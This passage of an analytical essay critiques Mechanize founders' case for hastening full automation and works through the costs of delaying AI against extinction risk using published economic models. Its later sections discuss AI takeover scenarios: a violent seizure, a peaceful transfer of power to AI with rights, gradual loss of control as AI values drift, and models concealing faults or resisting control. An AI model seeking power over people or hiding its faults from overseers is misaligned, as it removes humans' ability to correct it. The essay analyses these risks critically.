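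This is differential technological development in practice. Drago argues that people can often build the defense before the attack, just as they can make a bigger shield without first making bigger arrows. He also cites the Apollo program, in which the US government paid for technology that had no market yet and gave early makers of integrated circuits a reliable customer. Drago writes as if the founders had dismissed Apollo as useless, although their essay doesn't mention it. Apollo does show that a government can bring a technology forward by many years. But the effort did not last once the political reason for it had gone. The last crew left the Moon in 1972 and nobody landed there again in the next half century, whereas solar power kept growing because it became cheap.

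Drago adds that Mechanize is itself trying to change the order by speeding up automation before tools that assist workers have time to compete. The founders would say that automation wins in any order.

### Tools and replacements

They argue for this with the example of cleaning rooms. If each cleaner with good tools can clean 20 rooms a day, 50 cleaners can clean 1,000. Better tools let each cleaner do more rooms, but they don't add cleaners. With robots, an investor can build better machines and also more of them. Since people take 20 years to grow up and factories can make robots much faster, robots should eventually do nearly all the cleaning.

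The example leaves out the cases between a person with a vacuum cleaner and a building with no people in it. For instance, one person might oversee a thousand robots. If the robots cost $10 a room, the supervisor costs $200 a day, and each robot cleans one room a day, the supervisor adds 20 cents a room, or 2%. A law requiring a supervisor would then cost little, and a competitor without one would gain little. The savings from removing people could be much larger in work where they slow the machines down, such as checking for a day software that an AI system wrote in minutes. So the founders have a good case that AI will replace most labor in a task, but a weaker one that competition will always remove the last person.

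Drago offers two ways to favor tools that assist people. The first depends on what talented researchers choose to build. Few researchers can advance the best AI systems, and Drago cites a reported billion-dollar offer from Meta to one of them, who turned it down and later accepted more. Google's interest in Mechanize's small staff is consistent with this scarcity. If enough of these researchers chose to work on assistive tools, those tools would improve faster. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that companies are racing to automate AI research. If they succeed, they will depend less on what human researchers are willing to build.

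Drago also relies on demand. He argues that people threatened by automation will want tools that keep them competitive, and that they far outnumber the companies buying AI agents, so makers of assistive tools could get feedback and improve faster. He recognizes that this market would shrink if many people lost their incomes first, so he wants to build it now. But however much a worker wants to stay employed, the employer decides whom or what to pay, and will compare the worker and the tool with an agent that needs no salary.

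Drago's argument also relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and agents have since improved a lot. His proposals about ownership hold up better. He suggests models that act for one person and learn from that person's knowledge, and cheap systems that small firms can run themselves. These could give people an income from AI even where it does the work. Drago has a stake in this too, since his company is building such models.

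### Movements and individuals

Slavery was the hardest case in Erdil and Patel's argument over whether people can change history against economic pressure. Patel said that British abolitionists persuaded their country that slavery was wrong, and that Britain then used its power to suppress it. Erdil replied that industrialization had made slavery inefficient, and that growing wealth let people act on a preference for equality they had always held. He pointed out that Russia freed its serfs in the 1860s without British pressure.

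Historians have argued for decades about whether Britain abolished slavery for economic reasons. Eric Williams proposed in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies lost economic importance. In 1977 Seymour Drescher answered with trade figures showing that the slave colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Many historians have since accepted Drescher's view that abolition went against Britain's immediate economic interest. Parliament later paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and the navy spent decades intercepting slave ships. In the United States, slavery was profitable and expanding until the Civil War.

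The Russian example doesn't help Erdil much either, because defeat in the Crimean War and fear of peasant revolt weighed heavily in the tsar's decision to free the serfs. Patel's account leaves out the enslaved people who rebelled, above all in Haiti, where they ended slavery themselves. Even if Erdil is right that an industrial world would have abandoned slavery eventually, organized people ended it in several places while it was still profitable, and so changed the lives of millions who would not have lived to see economic forces end it.

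A single person can also matter. Drago mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Other officers and radars stood between his report and a launch, so he can't be credited with preventing a nuclear war alone, but he did lower the risk at a dangerous moment. He had no influence over whether nuclear weapons existed, so his case bears on how well people survive a technology, which is the part of the future that the founders' argument is least able to settle.

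### One willing country

The founders can answer most examples of national restraint by arguing that one permissive country is enough, though Besiroglu conceded that other countries might embargo it. Erdil added that a country growing on its own would need enough land and would have to catch up in industries where it had relied on imports. He thought growing alone would be harder but possible, and that the United States could do it.

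Developing advanced AI alone would be very hard for a small country today. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, made with Dutch machines, and most AI chips are in American data centers. *The Closing Window* warns that this may not last, because the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly and researchers are finding ways to train models across scattered computers. The one-country argument may therefore become stronger, so governments that want to keep the option of restraint have a reason to act early.

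The real test would be whether the leading countries could agree. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn, including that a country will not think a plan fair if it locks in a rival's lead. Before he co-wrote the essay, Erdil was less certain that coordination would fail. He told Patel that the world has "a surprising ability to coordinate" on leaving some technologies alone, and that a 10 to 20% chance of regulation effective enough to prevent explosive growth was not an unreasonable estimate.

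On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The order lasted less than three weeks and applied to models that already existed. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Laboratories that are behind may object, as the Soviet Union did in 1946, that the leaders would be freezing their own advantage. The June order shows that the government can delay AI, and the November proposal would extend that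 power if others agreed, but neither yet shows that people can choose to forgo AI altogether.

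## What calculations of the cost of delay show

If governments can delay AI, as the founders concede, the case for hurrying depends on how much a delay would cost and how much safety it would add. The founders have estimated the cost but not the gain in safety, because they doubt it would be large.

### What people would gain

Erdil told Patel that the gain in wealth and new products would probably be larger than the gain since 1800. Barnett and colleagues also hope that people will raise their own intelligence and control their emotions precisely. They don't estimate how likely any of this is or how soon it would come.

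Although Erdil expects wages to fall eventually, he thinks even people who own no capital will be much better off than they are today. In a forum discussion of the essay, Barnett said he expects people to live on interest and dividends, asset sales, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives, and jobs where customers want a human, perhaps childcare.

An automated economy could afford this. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax would raise as much as the whole world produces today. It is less clear that the owners of the machines would keep paying, and most people could be left dependent on institutions that don't exist yet. Critics in the same discussion pointed out that workers have bargaining power because employers need them, and one argued that rulers began to treat ordinary people well only when they needed them as soldiers. Rich democracies support retired people, which is some evidence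 for Barnett's view, but workers who expect to retire themselves vote for that support.

### The price of a year

Besiroglu told Patel that a year's delay might cost tens of trillions of dollars, based on simple models of how people value extra consumption. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year.

Erdil's figure was much larger. He said each year of delay might cause 100 million people now alive to die, or even 150 or 200 million. He multiplied 100 million by $10 million, a high-end estimate of the value of a statistical life. Economists get this value by taking the price put on a small reduction in the risk of death and scaling it up to one life. The product is $1 quadrillion, or about eight years of world output.

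Erdil's figure of 200 million deaths a year is too high. According to UN data, about 60 million people die each year from all causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. The total will rise as the world's population ages, but UN projections don't reach 100 million until after the middle of the century. One way to get 200 million is to divide the world's 8.2 billion people by the 40 or so years that the average person has left. Erdil may have done something similar, but most of those deaths are decades away.

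The figure of 60 million is an upper limit, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death, including those from accidents and wars. If AI prevented half of them, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Gradual progress in medicine would not by itself lower the total. If AI cut deaths to zero in ten equal yearly steps, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths in each of ten years, which still adds up to 60 million. The loss would be smaller if other research found some of the cures in the meantime, or if people gave less weight to later deaths.

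### When waiting pays

Counting only people now alive, a year's delay breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by the number of lives lost to the delay divided by the number of people extinction would kill. With 60 million deaths and 8.2 billion people, that is about 0.7 percentage points. Erdil's middle figure of 150 million deaths gives 1.8 points. The value placed on a life doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies both the lives lost to delay and the lives saved by reducing the risk.

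The share of the risk that a delay must remove depends on how large the risk is at the start. If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would have to remove about one-fourteenth of that risk to be worthwhile. If the chance were 1%, it would have to remove almost three-quarters. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, even removing the risk completely would justify a delay of no more than about seven years.

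This calculation treats every death as an equal loss, which makes sense only if AI gives the people it saves very long lives. Most people who die in a given year are old. If new cures gave each of them ten more years, a year's delay would mean losing 600 million years of life. Extinction would mean losing about 330 billion, assuming each person has 40 years left. The break-even figure would then fall to about 0.2 percentage points.

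Counting future generations changes the answer far more. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a civilization spread across the stars could contain so many people that even a tiny delay in getting there would be an enormous loss. Because extinction would prevent all of those lives, he concluded that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The break-even figure for a one-year delay is then millions of times smaller than 0.7 points.

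### Bostrom's case for haste

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only what would be best for people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it works, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

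A second model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Launching becomes the better choice once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, then with Bostrom's numbers people should launch after eight months, when it reaches about 19%.

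That wait of only months depends heavily on the death rate he assumes. He sets m₀ at one in 40, which would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. With the real rate of about 0.7%, the same formula gives a wait of almost 12 years, until the risk is down to 6%. The right wait is somewhat shorter, about a decade, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

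Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay. He also notes that a badly designed pause could push development into military programs or less careful countries. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and according to a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper leaves out other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

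### Growth against extinction

Economists have also asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Their answers depend mainly on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. When it is higher than 1, well-being can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however rich people get.

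Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. With a risk aversion of 2, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. If AI instead brought infinite consumption at once but no medical progress, the limit would be only 7.1%. Longer lives matter more because extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in this way.

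Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count consumption but not longer lives. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, they find that people should accept a 45% risk of extinction if risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, apparently a misprint for the 0.0028 in their results.)

| Model | What AI provides | Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
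|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | None | 97% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life instead of 40 | None | 33% |
| Jones | 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth and half the death rate | 2 | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1.5 | 0.28% |

The founders' best argument for full automation is therefore medical. Material abundance alone justifies little risk unless people value extra wealth almost without limit.

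Every figure in the table compares launching AI now with never having it, which the founders think is impossible, so the figures are little help in deciding whether to hurry. Suppose the risk is 5% and two years of safety work would halve it. Under Jones's model with medical gains, launching AI now would be better than never having it. Waiting two years would be better still, because it would reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points, while the delay would do harm equivalent to about 1.5 points. Jones recognizes that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the model and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, found that pausing was optimal in some cases.

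Spending on safety can also reduce the danger from AI without delaying it. Jones's 2025 paper assesses such spending using the same $10 million value of life that Erdil uses to show that delay is expensive. An American who values life at that rate should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. After allowing for uncertainty about how well the spending would work, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

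Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) gives the founders more support. If dangerous technologies already exist, stagnation leaves people exposed to them year after year. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people rich enough to spend more on safety. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged only if doing them faster doesn't make each one more dangerous. The founders' advice to hurry depends on the same condition.

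### How much safety a delay would buy

The founders' first reason for thinking delay achieves little is Erdil's point that alignment research needs large models. Bostrom partly agrees. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AI systems reach human-level ability, when researchers can test those systems and use them to help with the work. He advises moving quickly to that point and then, in many of his scenarios, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The need for large models is a good reason not to pause too early, but it makes a later pause more valuable.

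*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a later essay by the founders (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), points out that engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. They say OpenAI made its models more controllable in the same way. They expect a long middle stage in which AI is powerful enough to resist control sometimes but too weak to take over the world, which would leave time to correct mistakes. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks there will be only one chance to get AI right. But engineers need time to notice and fix each fault, and they can't fix one that a model conceals, so the argument favors gradual development more than speed.

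The founders' second reason is that nobody can predict the distant effects of present actions. Besiroglu repeated the economist Robin Hanson's question about what someone in the 1500s could have done to improve the world today. Erdil added that before the Second World War the British government expected more casualties from bombing in the first three weeks than Britain suffered in six years. Patel replied that bombing did become terribly destructive, citing one raid on Tokyo that killed 84,000 people. He also argued that nobody today needs to steer events a thousand years away, because influencing the coming period of rapid change would be enough.

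Patel is right about the calculation for people now alive. It requires judging whether AI might kill them in the next few decades, and promising medical cures requires predicting events over the same period. The example from the 1500s is a stronger objection to *Astronomical Waste*, which depends on present choices having effects for millions of years.

The third reason is Besiroglu's view that no single laboratory's decisions will matter much. Many companies will decide how to use AI, but only a few train the most capable models. A flaw in one of those models could affect every company that uses it, so safety work at those few laboratories could matter a great deal.

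### Peaceful and violent takeovers

In the forum discussion, Barnett distinguished two ways AI systems might come to run the world. He considers a violent seizure of power bad but unlikely, and doubts that a pause would make it much less likely. He thinks a peaceful transfer, in which AI systems gain legal rights and people willingly hand over power, would probably be good or at least neutral.

Barnett added that even if a pause did reduce the danger of violence, the billions of lives that faster development could save would justify accepting that danger. AI may be able to save billions of lives in total, but moving its arrival forward modestly would save far fewer. At 60 million deaths a year, AI would have to arrive almost 17 years earlier to save one billion people.

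Jan Kulveit, who researches how people could gradually lose power to AI, objected that Barnett had once seen the peaceful route differently. In a comment about two years earlier, Barnett had described people handing power to AI systems whose values then drifted, until people lost control or died out. He had called this somewhat likely and very bad. Barnett replied that he still largely agreed with the scenario but had failed to distinguish voluntary from violent loss of power. The scenario remains a problem for his present view, because a transfer that begins peacefully could end in extinction.

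Kulveit also argued that the founders ignore the possibility that societies will get better at coordinating, perhaps with the help of AI, and so gain more control over which technologies they develop. Another participant answered that this might take centuries, while AI might take only decades. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to choose a different future altogether, but a short delay would require much less of governments. Another critic compared reaching full automation to stopping a car, which a driver can do by braking or by hitting a wall. Even if full automation is certain, people who build it later may know more about how to do it well.

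### What one company can change

Barnett and colleagues write that their only real choice is to hasten full automation or wait for others to begin it. If others would soon do the same work, Mechanize makes little difference, so the founders can't use this argument to reduce their blame for the risks while claiming full credit for the cures.

A small effect on the date could still matter. If AI would prevent 60 million deaths a year, bringing it forward by one day would save about 164,000 people. But if doing so also raised the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points, it would cause about as many deaths on average. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the founders cannot know whether hurrying would save more lives than it would take on average.
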